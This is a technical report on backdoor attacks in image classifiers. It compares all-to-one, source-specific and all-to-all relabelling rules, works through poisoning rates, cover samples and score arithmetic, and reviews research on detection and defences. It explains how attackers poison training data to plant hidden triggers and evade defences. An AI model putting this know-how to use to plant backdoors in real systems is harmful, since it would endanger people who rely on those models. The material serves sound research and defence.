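# Why Source-Specific and All-to-All Backdoors Depend on Both the Trigger and the Class of the Input

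## Backdoors in image classifiers and three rules for relabelling

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Training adjusts the program's many numerical weights until its labels agree with those on a set of example pictures. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training. The classifier still labels ordinary pictures correctly, but it returns a label the attacker wants when a picture contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the *trigger*. Tests on ordinary pictures do not expose the fault because those pictures lack the trigger.

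In the most common kind of backdoor, every picture with the trigger gets the same wrong label. In other kinds, the wrong label also depends on what the picture shows. A sticker might make the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs without affecting other signs (a source-specific backdoor), or label each kind of sign as a different kind (an all-to-all backdoor). These backdoors require the network to use both the trigger and the class of the input, and researchers have drawn several conclusions from that about how hard they are to plant and to find.

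### From picture to class scores

The classifiers here are neural networks. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. For example, a small network for classifying handwritten digits takes in a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, respond to local shapes. A further layer condenses their output into 512 activations, from which the network computes ten scores, one per digit.

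The activations of the last hidden layer, here 512 of them, are the *representation* of the picture x, written R(x). The score of class c is a weighted sum of them:

score_c(x) = w_c · R(x) + b_c

Here w_c is the list of weights for class c, and b_c is a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Because each score is just a weighted sum of the entries of R(x) plus a constant, a trigger in the picture can change the label only by changing the representation R(x).

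Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the total loss over the training pictures. The usual loss for each picture is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the picture's label. On correctly labelled data, the network learns *class features*, meaning whatever it uses to recognise a class on clean pictures. But the loss compares the prediction only with the given label, so training fits wrong labels in the same way as correct ones.

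### The first case

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into an attack in *BadNets*. They imagined a user who hires an outside company to train a network and checks the result on her own clean pictures. The company picks a share of the training pictures at random, adds copies that carry the trigger, gives the copies the labels it wants and trains on the enlarged set. Each copy is a *poisoned sample*, and the *poisoning rate* is the number of poisoned samples as a share of the training set.

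In one version of the attack on the digit network, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the clean pictures are always dark. Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks, one for every ordered pair of digits, each meant to make the network label the first digit as the second. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some runs it was lower. The network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered pictures of the chosen digit. In some runs they had to change the step size and the batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who runs the training can do.

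*BadNets* then tested photographs of American road signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger's pattern. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) trace neural-network backdoors back to 2013 but say they proliferated from 2017, with *BadNets* and two other papers.

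Much of the later work assumes a weaker attacker, one who supplies part of the training data and has no hand in the training itself. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, work with such an attacker and write the stamping of a trigger as

A(x) = (1 − κ) · x + κ · δ

where δ is the pattern and κ is a mask that sets, pixel by pixel, how much of the pattern shows. For a solid patch, κ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the patch simply replaces the pixels beneath it.

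### The running example and the rule G

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. A poisoning rate of 0.2% therefore means poisoning 100 images. The classes, with their usual numbers, are airplane (0), automobile (1), bird (2), cat (3), deer (4), dog (5), frog (6), horse (7), ship (8) and truck (9). The example trigger is a white square of three by three pixels, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used for most of their CIFAR-10 experiments in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*.

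In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) borrow malware research's distinction between the trigger, which sets off an attack, and the payload, which determines what the attack does. For a classifier, the payload is a relabelling rule, a function G that takes a picture's true class y and returns the label the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Clean pictures should still be labelled y. The attacker chooses G, but a trained network may not always follow it.

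In an *all-to-one* backdoor, G(y) = t for every y, where t is a single target class. In a *source-specific* backdoor, the attacker picks a set S of source classes and sets G(y) = t if y is in S and G(y) = y otherwise. In an *all-to-all* backdoor, each class has its own target, usually the next class, so G(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes and the last class maps to the first. All three use the same white square for every class.

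| Rule on CIFAR-10 | G(y) | Triggered cat | Triggered frog | Triggered truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, target airplane | 0 | airplane | airplane | airplane |
| Source-specific, source cat, target airplane | 0 if y = 3, otherwise y | airplane | frog | truck |
| All-to-X with X = 2 | 9 if y is 3, 5 or 6, otherwise 5 | truck | truck | dog |
| All-to-all | (y + 1) mod 10 | deer | horse | airplane |

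The third row belongs to a family that Wang and colleagues call *all-to-X*. The attacker divides the K classes into X groups and gives each group its own target, so G can return X different labels. The table shows a mapping that their method found for X = 2, in which cats, dogs and frogs become trucks and the other seven classes become dogs. X = 1 is the all-to-one rule, and X = K, where every class is its own group, is the all-to-all rule. An experimenter can vary X from 1 to K while keeping the trigger and the number of poisoned samples fixed.

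Source-specific rules do not fit on that scale, because under them most classes keep their own labels. They vary instead in the number of source classes, which *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) notes can be anywhere from one to K − 1. With K − 1 source classes, the rule is all-to-one, because images of the remaining class already have the target label. The same paper treats a backdoor with many targets as K separate attacks that share a trigger, each with its own pair of source and target classes.

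A backdoor can have several targets and still depend only on the trigger. An attacker can do this by planting several triggers, each with its own target. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) takes this approach with networks that classify event-camera recordings, where a short delay in the recording leads to one label and a longer delay leads to another. Because the trigger alone determines the label, Wang and colleagues treat attacks of this type as a set of all-to-one backdoors. The input also matters when a single trigger has to lead to different labels.

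### Measuring success, and measuring leakage

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs from source classes to which the classifier assigns the attacker's label. The source classes are all classes except the target for an all-to-one backdoor, and all K classes for an all-to-all backdoor.

Papers differ on which triggered pictures to count in the attack success rate. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) count all of them, including those whose true class is already the target, and note that some other papers leave these out. They call the difference small, especially when the rate is close to 100%, but it grows as the rate falls. If half of the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures from the nine other classes are classified as airplanes and the airplanes are still classified as airplanes, the success rate is 50% without the airplanes and 55% with them. An all-to-all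 rule has no class that is its own target, so its rate gets no such increase, and counting every picture can slightly favour all-to-one in a comparison between the two rules.

For a source-specific backdoor, the success rate measures only what the trigger does to images from the source class. Suppose the attacker wants triggered cats to be classified as airplanes and all other classes to be unaffected. A network that classifies every picture with the white square as an airplane would score 100% on triggered cats, but its backdoor would be all-to-one. The *false-trigger rate* detects this. It is the share of triggered inputs from classes other than the source and target that the network assigns to the target class. Target-class images are excluded because they are supposed to get that label, and on CIFAR-10 with one source class, including them would raise the rate of a flawless backdoor to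 about 11%. The false-trigger rate is 100% in the all-to-one network, and both rates are close to zero in a network that ignores the trigger. Only a high success rate together with a low false-trigger rate shows that the class of the picture made a difference.

The 90 digit attacks in *BadNets* illustrate the gap. In the attack meant to make the network label 1s as 5s, the 0.09% error on triggered 1s does not measure how the bright pixel affected 7s.

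Attackers lower the false-trigger rate by adding *cover samples*, training pictures from non-source classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Tang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training set and added cover samples amounting to a further 0.1%. The network then assigned the target label to 97% of triggered source-class images and misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Their paper also uses a "global misclassification rate", which covers triggered images from all classes, including the source classes, so it is not a false-trigger rate. *CASSOCK* (2022) proposes another source-specific attack and argues that earlier ones could hardly reach a good trade-off between attack success and false triggers. This trade-off hints that training does not automatically separate the source classes from the rest.

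### Can the trigger decide alone?

Gao and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of backdoor by whether the outcome depends on the trigger alone or on both the trigger and the class of the input. This distinction describes the attacker's rule, but it may or may not also describe what happens inside the trained network.

Gu and colleagues imagine an attacker who can add parts to the network. An all-to-one backdoor would need only one small extra network to detect the trigger and a merging layer that then outputs the target label. For the all-to-all attack on digits, they imagine a second full copy of the digit classifier with its output labels shifted by one, and a detector that chooses between the two copies. Both designs use the same detector, but the second also needs a working digit classifier on the path that the trigger switches on.

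A real attacker who poisons data cannot add parts to the network, so training has to fit the backdoor into the same weights that do the ordinary work. Under an all-to-one rule, those weights can come to hold a *standalone trigger feature*, an internal signal for the trigger that changes the prediction whatever else the picture shows. Under the other rules, such a signal would give wrong answers, since it would assign the frog to the same class as the cat. The trigger therefore seems to need a *class-dependent effect*, one that changes the class scores differently for pictures of different classes. Arithmetic on the scores can show whether it strictly needs one, and the answer differs between rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces one.

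If class-dependent backdoors require more of the network, three things should follow, and researchers have claimed all three. The first is a lower attack success rate for the same number of poisoned samples. With 100 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured 87.8% for the all-to-one rule and 43.8% for the cyclic all-to-all rule. The drop is not inevitable, however. The all-to-all attack in *BadNets*, with far more poisoned data and much easier images, succeeded on over 99% of triggered digits.

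The second claim is that these backdoors need more poisoned samples to reach a given success rate. This may restate the first claim, because if a curve of success against poisoning rate lies further to the right, it also lies lower at any fixed rate. The claims differ only if the class-dependent backdoor's success rate levels off at a lower maximum, so that no amount of extra poison closes the gap.

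The third claim is that a backdoor should be harder to detect if its trigger works only in combination with class features. Tang and colleagues found that, in an ordinary all-to-one backdoor, the representations of poisoned images are clearly separated from those of clean images in the target class, and that this separation shrinks when the backdoor is source-specific. Many defences search for traces of this kind, either in the representations or in the network's response to the trigger. If the traces are fainter, these defences may fail to detect the backdoor.

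## What each rule requires the trigger to do

Two short calculations show how much more a class-dependent rule requires of a network than a rule that depends only on the trigger. Both are idealised and original to this report. The first calculates how much the trigger reveals about a training picture's label. The second works out which rules a network could follow if the trigger only added a constant to each class score.

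### How much the trigger reveals about the label

Suppose an attacker draws poisoned samples evenly from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and uses an all-to-X rule with X groups of equal size. Before anyone looks at a training picture, its label could be any of ten equally likely classes. Picking out one of ten equally likely options takes log2(10) = 3.32 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the picture turns out to carry the white square, its label must be one of the X targets, and picking out the right one takes a further log2(X) bits. The trigger alone has supplied the difference:

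information from the trigger = log2(10) − log2(X) = log2(10/X)

The network also needs the class of the picture to choose the target. If it detects the trigger but uses nothing else in the picture, it can do no better than give each of the X targets a probability of 1/X, so its average training loss on the poisoned samples is at least ln(X).

| X | Bits from the trigger alone | Bits the class must supply | Lowest loss on poisoned samples using the trigger alone |
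|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all-to-one) | 3.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.32 | 1.61 |
| 10 (all-to-all) | 0 | 3.32 | 2.30 |

Under the all-to-one rule, the network can reach zero loss on poisoned samples using only the square. Under the all-to-all rule, the square alone does not make any of the ten labels more likely. The network needs both the square and the class to determine the label, because a cat is labeled "cat" without the square and "deer" with it.

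The X = 2 rule in the earlier table sends three classes to truck and seven to dog, so a network that detects only the square can be right 70% of the time by always answering "dog". Because the groups are unequal, the trigger supplies 2.44 bits, slightly more than the 2.32 it supplies when they are equal.

Counting bits measures how much the class has to contribute, not how hard that contribution is to learn. Wang and colleagues split an all-to-X backdoor into two steps: the network recognises which group a picture belongs to, then predicts that group's target. They argue that a group of cats and dogs is easier to recognise than a group of dogs and trucks, because similar classes need a simpler boundary around them, but both groupings give the same number of bits. The count still puts the rules in the same order as the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured, which fall as X rises.

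For a source-specific backdoor, the trigger's information depends on the cover samples. Suppose triggered cats should become airplanes. The share of triggered training pictures that have the label "airplane" is

share = attack / (attack + cover)

where "attack" is the number of poisoned cats and "cover" the number of cover samples. With no cover samples the share is 100%. With the mixture that Tang and colleagues used, 2% attack and 0.1% cover, it is 95%. If the attacker raises the cover samples to 1% of the training set, it falls to 67%.

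When every triggered training picture shows a cat, two rules fit the training data equally well: "airplane if the square is present" and "airplane if the square is present and the picture shows a cat". A rule based on class alone doesn't fit, because clean cats keep their label. The attacker wants the model to learn the second rule, but the two rules differ only on triggered pictures of other classes, and the training set contains none. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on which is easier to learn.

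Cover samples break the tie, but only weakly when there are few of them. A network that relied on the square alone would be wrong on one triggered training picture in 21 at a cover rate of 0.1%, and on one in three at 1%. If the cover samples are spread evenly over the eight classes other than cat and airplane, the class must supply 0.42 bits at the lower rate and 1.92 bits at the higher. So by choosing the number of cover samples, the attacker can make a source-specific backdoor nearly all-to-one as far as the labels go, or place it between X = 2 and X = 5.

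### Which rules a fixed shift can carry out

The labels show that the network must combine the trigger with the class. They leave open whether plain addition is enough to combine them.

Take an idealised classifier that gives a clean picture a score of 10 for its true class and 0 for each of the other nine. Let the trigger add an amount d_c to the score of class c, the same amount for every picture. This is a *fixed shift*. It is what happens if the trigger adds one and the same list of numbers v to every representation, since

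score_c = w_c · (R(x) + v) + b_c = (clean score of c) + w_c · v

and the last term does not involve the picture x. The idea has some support in the literature. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, describes a backdoor as something that "essentially shifts" the input in feature space. It adds that the layers which turn features into predictions are in practice simple, often a single layer, and behave almost linearly.

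For an all-to-one backdoor, the attacker needs d_airplane = 12 and zero for every other class. A triggered frog then scores 10 for frog and 12 for airplane. The same values work for inputs from every other class, so the trigger's effect need not depend on the input's class.

**Source-specific.** Here a fixed shift also works, which is less obvious. Let d_airplane = 5 and d_cat = −10.

| Triggered picture of | Airplane score | Cat score | Frog score | Prediction |
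|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 + 5 = 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | airplane |
| Frog | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 | frog |
| Airplane | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 | airplane |

Suppose a trigger lowers the cat score and modestly raises the airplane score on every image. On a cat image, cat is the only class with a high score, so this is enough to make the model predict airplane. On a frog image, lowering the cat score doesn't change the prediction because that score was already low, and the airplane score doesn't rise enough to exceed the frog score. A source-specific backdoor therefore does not strictly need a *class-dependent effect*. The clean scores already depend on the class, so the trigger can shift them the same way on every image.

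On a triggered cat, airplane leads frog by d_airplane − d_frog. On a triggered frog, frog leads airplane by 10 + d_frog − d_airplane. Whatever shifts the attacker chooses, the two leads add up to 10, which is frog's lead over airplane on a clean frog. The shift above makes each lead 5. Raising airplane's lead on triggered cats to 9 leaves frog with a lead of 1 on triggered frogs. Raising it to 12 makes the model classify triggered frogs as airplanes too, so the backdoor is all-to-one again.

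If every clean score is exactly 10, the even split gives perfect success and no false triggers, but real scores vary from picture to picture. With a boost of 5, the network would classify a blurred frog with a clean lead of only 4 as an airplane. It would not do the same for a cat picture on which it scores some third class at 6. Any shift that makes the attack work on the cat also makes false triggers more likely on pictures like the frog, so success trades off against false triggering, as it does in experiments.

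The amount to divide also shrinks when the source class looks like another class. Suppose the network gives clean cats a score of 7 for dog. Once the trigger has lowered the cat score, boosting airplane by 5 makes the network label triggered cats as dogs. Airplane now needs a boost of more than 7, which leaves triggered dogs with a lead of less than 3. In general, the amount to divide for a class c is its clean lead over the target on pictures of c, minus its clean lead over the target on pictures of the source class. This is 10 − 0 for frogs and 10 − 7 for dogs. If this account is roughly right, an attacker should find it harder to confine a trigger to cats than to a class that closely resembles no other.

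The all-to-all rule requires triggered cats to become deer, so deer must gain more than 10 on cat (d_deer − d_cat > 10). Triggered deer must become dogs, so d_dog − d_deer > 10. There are ten such conditions, the last being that triggered trucks become airplanes. When they are added, each shift appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides sum to zero. The right-hand sides sum to 100, so no fixed set of shifts can satisfy all ten conditions.

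The same sum fails for any positive clean leads, and so for any classifier that labels clean pictures correctly. It also fails for any other rule that relabels every class. If you go from a class to its target, then to that class's target, and so on, you must eventually return to a class you have already passed, because there are only ten. The gains around that loop sum to zero, but each of them has to be positive. In the X = 2 rule in the earlier table, the loop has just two classes, since dogs become trucks and trucks become dogs. The all-to-one rule avoids this contradiction because airplanes stay airplanes, so every path ends there.

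The argument also limits partial success. Take ten pictures, one from each class, all classified correctly when clean. At least one of the ten conditions must fail, so at most nine of the triggered pictures can get the attacker's label. On a balanced test set, a fixed shift therefore cannot make the cyclic all-to-all rule succeed more than 90% of the time if the ten-class classifier is accurate. With the idealised scores the limit is 10%, because every triggered picture either keeps its label or moves to the one class with the largest shift. That class is the attacker's label only for pictures from the class just before it in the cycle.

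Given those limits, the trigger must have had effects that differed between classes in the network Gu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, because their all-to-all attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with very few errors on clean digits. The 43.8% success rate that Wang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images is weaker evidence. It is well above 10% but below 90%, and a fixed shift could in principle reach it if, for example, the next class already had the second-highest clean score on many pictures.

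### AND and XOR

The difference between the two class-dependent rules corresponds to the difference between the logical functions AND and XOR ("exclusive or"). AND is true when both of its inputs are true, and XOR is true when exactly one is.

Under the source-specific rule, a picture's label changes to airplane only if the square is present and the picture shows a cat. This is an AND, which a threshold on a sum can compute. If the square and the cat each add 1, a triggered cat totals 2, while a clean cat or a triggered frog totals only 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. Any threshold that works must lie between 1 and 2, so its distances from the two totals add up to 1. The lead is divided as in the previous calculation, but on a smaller scale. The all-to-one rule is even easier to compute. It is an OR, since the prediction should be airplane if the square is present or the picture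 shows an airplane, and a threshold of 0.5 on the corresponding sum computes it.

An all-to-all backdoor on a classifier with only two classes, numbered 0 and 1, is XOR:

| Class of the picture | Trigger | Required label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | 0 |
| 0 | present | 1 |
| 1 | absent | 1 |
| 1 | present | 0 |

No threshold on a weighted sum can produce these labels. Let the trigger contribute a, let class 1 contribute b, and let the label be 1 when the total exceeds θ. The first row requires 0 < θ. The second and third require a > θ and b > θ, so a + b > 2θ > θ. But the fourth row requires a + b < θ, which is a contradiction. This is the loop argument with two classes.

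One non-linear unit before the final sum removes the problem. Write T for the trigger and C for the class, each 0 or 1, and let

h = max(0, T + C − 1)

which is 1 only when the trigger and class 1 are both there. Then T + C − 2h gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows, as required. The function max(0, ·) is the *ReLU*, the non-linearity in most of the image classifiers discussed here.

The same repair works for ten classes if the network has ten units of the form max(0, 10T + e_i − 10), where e_i is 10 if the picture shows class i and 0 otherwise. Unit i is 10 on triggered pictures of class i and 0 on everything else. If each unit adds 1.2 times its value to the score of the next class, a triggered cat gets 12 for deer and 10 for cat, and triggered pictures of the other nine classes also move to the next class. Each unit is an AND detector for one pair of source and target, which mirrors the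 decomposition in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set*. This construction shows that one extra non-linear layer is enough, but not that ten units are the minimum or that training would find this solution.

A source-specific backdoor can work by adding the effects of the trigger and the class, though only with a small margin, but an all-to-all backdoor needs a non-linear unit somewhere before the scores that combines the two.

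### How real triggers depart from the fixed shift

Real networks break the idealisation in several ways, and most of them help the attacker.

Even in a linear classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixels, a solid patch shifts the scores by only approximately a fixed amount. The patch removes the contribution of the pixels it covers, and that contribution varies with the picture. A white square may cover sky in one photograph and fur in another. The bright corner pixel on the digits produces an exactly fixed shift, because the pixel beneath is always dark. A linear classifier that labels clean digits correctly therefore could not carry an all-to-all backdoor through that pixel, however many poisoned samples the attacker added.

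In a deep network, the trigger's signal passes through layers of ReLU units before it reaches the scores. A unit with a negative input outputs zero, which blocks the signal. Cats and frogs activate different units, so the same patch in the same position can change their scores by different amounts. Some class-dependence may therefore arise from how the network already processes pictures, and training can then strengthen the part that lowers the loss. The calculations are not enough to determine whether training does this easily, so that has to be tested by experiment.

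A trigger can also depart from the fixed shift in a way that does not help with the harder rules. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an all-to-one trigger as a transformation that sends most inputs into a single "backdoor region" of the feature space, where the classifier outputs the target label, and looks for other triggers that lead to the same region. In the extreme case, every triggered picture lands on exactly the same point, so the trigger has overwritten the class features. Its effect on the scores differs between classes, since a cat loses its high cat score and a frog its high frog score. But every triggered picture ends up with the same scores and the same label, so the attacker can only have an all-to-one backdoor. An all-to-all backdoor needs a class-dependent effect that leaves enough of the class features intact for the network to choose among ten labels.

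Attackers who are free to vary the trigger can instead put the class-dependence into the pattern itself. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) calls a trigger *positive* for a picture if adding it already moves a clean classifier's output towards the attacker's label. Its standard example is a perturbation optimised separately for each picture to push the prediction in a chosen direction. The paper describes most backdoor triggers as *neutral*, meaning that the link between trigger and label is independent of the link between input and label. The white square is a natural example. With a neutral trigger, all the class-dependence has to come from training, which is the situation the two calculations describe.

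### Published work on linear backdoors

Several researchers have argued that backdoors are unusually linear. Their results agree with the calculations for rules with one target but mostly don't cover all-to-all backdoors.

The clearest results are for linear models, which have no hidden layers. *AEVA* (2021), a method for detecting backdoors in networks that the defender can only query, includes a lemma about a linear model fitted by least squares to a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, with the same target value for every poisoned example. As the number of poisoned examples grows, the input change that an optimiser finds when searching for an attack on the model concentrates entirely on the trigger's pixels. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) constructs an attack on linear models from a single poisoned sample, which is a chosen direction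 in the input space scaled up to sufficient strength. It also extends the construction to ReLU networks with several layers and bounds the loss of performance on clean data. Both papers give their poisoned samples one label, so the trigger only has to move inputs towards that label, which in a linear model takes a fixed shift in the output. By the arithmetic above, no matching result can hold for the cyclic all-to-all rule on a linear classifier that is accurate on clean data, at least for a trigger whose effect does not depend on the pixels it covers.

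According to a theorem in *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022), the backdoor region of a deep network's input space is a single hyperplane if every triggered picture gets the target label and no other pattern has that effect. In the paper's example, inputs have three coordinates and the trigger sets the third to a fixed value. Stamping the trigger moves any input onto a plane, and every point on that plane has the target label.

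The theorem is true but describes the stamping more than the network. A three-by-three white square fixes 27 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, so all pictures with the square lie in the flat set where those 27 numbers have those values. ("Hyperplane" is a loose word for a set with 27 fixed coordinates.) This is true for every network, poisoned or not, and under every rule. The rules differ in how the network divides the set into labels. Under the all-to-one rule, the whole set has one label. Under the all-to-all rule, the network has to divide the set into ten parts, along boundaries that follow those between the ordinary classes. The theorem assumes a single target label, so it covers the first case but not the second. Wang, Ding and colleagues reason elsewhere in the paper that in all-to-all attacks the network must first work out the original label and then convert it to the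 target, which agrees with the XOR argument.

They also found that in a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 in a way that confined the backdoor to certain neurons, triggered pictures drove the inputs of those neurons above zero, where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged and so behaves linearly. They therefore built a training procedure called NONE, which resets neurons that behave too linearly and discards the training pictures responsible. On CIFAR-10, across three network architectures, NONE reduced the success rate of single-target attacks from 100% to between 1% and 5%.

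NONE worked about as well on label-specific attacks, in which pictures of different classes have different targets, reducing their success rate from between 79% and 97% to just over 1%. This could be reconciled with the proof that such a rule cannot be linear if the network detects the trigger in much the same way under every rule, with strongly driven neurons, and uses the class features only afterwards to choose the output. Resetting the detector would then disable both kinds of backdoor. Gu and colleagues imagined this layout, with one detector used in two ways. But NONE also removes suspected poisoned pictures from the training set, which would weaken any backdoor, so the result does not show which neurons implemented the backdoor.

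In the broadest study, *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) identified the 3% of neurons that contributed most on poisoned pictures. They added random noise to the inputs of this sub-network and measured how well a linear fit predicted the change in each layer's output from the change in its input. The score is the R² of the fit, which is 1 for a perfectly linear response. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a patch trigger scored 0.99 and a clean network scored 0.47. A *composite* attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects instead of an artificial pattern, scored 0.68. From results like these, they conclude that a successful backdoor forms a hyperplane early in training which then persists, though their proof relies partly on the measured scores.

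Zhang and colleagues' second measure, *orthogonality*, is the angle between the average training gradient on clean pictures and the average on triggered ones. The gradient is the direction in which training would move the weights, so a large angle means that the backdoor and the ordinary task would move them in unrelated directions. They treat about 70 degrees as effectively unrelated in a deep network.

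They applied both measures to source-specific backdoors, with a training step that kept the trigger from affecting other classes. They tested three pairs of source and target classes and three kinds of trigger. The table compares the results with those for all-to-one backdoors at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Trigger | Linearity, all-to-one | Linearity, source-specific | Angle, all-to-one | Angle, source-specific |
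|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 79° | 47° to 50° |
| Pattern blended over the whole picture | 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 73° | 50° to 52° |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 60° | 50° to 53° |

Zhang and colleagues predicted that confining a backdoor to one source class would reduce both the angle and the linearity. With a patch trigger, the angle falls by about 30 degrees, which they attribute to the backdoor using the same features as the ordinary task. The linearity hardly changes, as one would expect if addition can carry out a source-specific rule. The network needs class features, so the two tasks begin to share weights, but it can use those features without a non-linear interaction. Linearity drops more with the other two triggers, which fits the prediction better.

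They suggest the term *conditional linearity* for this case: the network responds linearly to the trigger on pictures of the source class and not on others. This is a reasonable guess, but their table gives one linearity score per network and does not separate the source class from the rest. The same experiment offers weak evidence that these attacks may be harder when the source class resembles another class. The attack from class 3 to class 6, cat to frog in the usual numbering, had both the lowest success rate and the most false triggers for all three kinds of trigger. Cats resemble dogs, as in the example where the available lead shrank from 10 to 3. However, three pairs are too few to conclude much, and the result may partly reflect something specific to frogs as a target.

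A linearity score of 0.99 does not prove that an all-to-one trigger acts as a fixed shift. The score measures whether a chosen set of neurons responds proportionally to small random changes, layer by layer. A fixed shift means that the trigger adds the same amounts to the class scores for every picture. A ReLU network can have the first property without the second because it consists of linear pieces, and triggered cats and triggered frogs can lie on different pieces with different slopes. For the same reason, a high score for an all-to-all backdoor would not contradict the loop argument.

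Zhang and colleagues did not test an all-to-all backdoor, and later work has mostly adopted their two properties unchanged. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), for example, cites both in its account of how backdoors work. An easy and more direct test would be to stamp the square on clean pictures, record the change in all ten scores, and average the changes separately for each true class. If the trigger caused a fixed shift, the ten rows of averages, one per class, would be nearly identical. In a working all-to-all backdoor the rows have to differ, and the largest relative gain in each row should belong to the next class.

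## How an all-to-one trigger becomes a feature that works alone

An all-to-one backdoor only needs to add the same amounts to the class scores of every picture with the trigger, so a network can implement one using the trigger alone. But the poisoned pictures also show cats, frogs and trucks, and training could tie the target label to those as well. Which of these the network learns depends on how much each lowers the loss and how early in training it does so.

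### The trigger as a planted shortcut

Machine-learning researchers call a solution of this sort a *shortcut*. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a *spurious* correlation as one between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that relies on the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds, because most waterbirds appear in front of water.

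That correlation exists in the world. Others come from how people collect data, as when every waterbird picture happens to have a photographer's signature. The survey puts data poisoning in this second group, as a case where somebody creates the correlation on purpose.

The white square's spurious correlation with the target label is perfect. If an attacker poisons 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with the target airplane and adds no cover samples, every training picture with the square has the label "airplane". The square therefore has none of the exceptions that increase training loss when a network relies on the water background.

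The survey gives several reasons why models take shortcuts, and they apply well to the square. Training labels specify the answer but not how to reach it. Training also tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn, called *simplicity bias*, and it favours the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier. The square is the same 27 numbers in the same place every time, whereas cats differ in pose, colour and lighting. A bird classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, so ordinary tests can expose it. But the square never appears in ordinary pictures, so a network can learn the shortcut alongside the class features.

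### How the detector grows

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a training step on a picture raises the score of its label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that label. It lowers the score of every other class in proportion to that class's own probability. In an untrained network with ten classes, each probability is about 0.1, so the step raises the label's score in proportion to 0.9 and lowers each of the other nine in proportion to 0.1.

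Suppose one entry of the representation is 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise. All 100 poisoned pictures raise the weight from this entry to the airplane score, by a total of 90. Suppose another entry is 1 for blue backgrounds, which occur in 1,000 airplane pictures, 600 ship pictures and 400 bird pictures. The airplane pictures raise its airplane weight by 900 and the ship and bird pictures lower it by 100, for a net increase of 800, or 0.4 per picture. The square's weight rises by 0.9 per picture because no picture lowers it, but its total increase is smaller because so few pictures are poisoned.

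The poisoning rate matters even for a trigger that predicts the label perfectly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three vision transformers (a type of image classifier) that had already learned from clean pictures and were trained further on poisoned ones from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the two smaller networks gave the attacker's label to fewer than 0.2% of triggered pictures, while the largest did so for 97%. At 10%, all three did so for more than 97%.

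When training starts, a real network has no detector for the square, only random filters, some of which respond slightly to a bright patch. The trigger's effect on the airplane score is roughly the strength of that response multiplied by the weight that connects it to the score. Training changes each factor in proportion to the size of the other, so the effect grows slowly at first and then speeds up.

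The trigger's effect also stops growing, because once the network gives a poisoned picture a probability of 0.99 for airplane, the gradient from that picture on the airplane logit has a size of only 0.01. So the effect only needs to outweigh the class features in the pictures that the attacker poisoned. If those pictures are all cats, training doesn't require the trigger to outweigh the features of a frog.

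### Traffic signs, with one source class or ten

Tang and colleagues tested how far a trigger carries over to classes that the attacker never poisoned. They trained a small eight-layer network on GTSRB, which has about 39,000 training pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They stamped a box, the trigger, on 200 pictures from each source class and changed the labels to class 0, which was always the target. They added no cover samples. They varied the number of source classes from one to ten. To separate the effect of more classes from that of more pictures, they also trained networks with up to 2,000 poisoned pictures from a single class. They averaged each figure over five runs.

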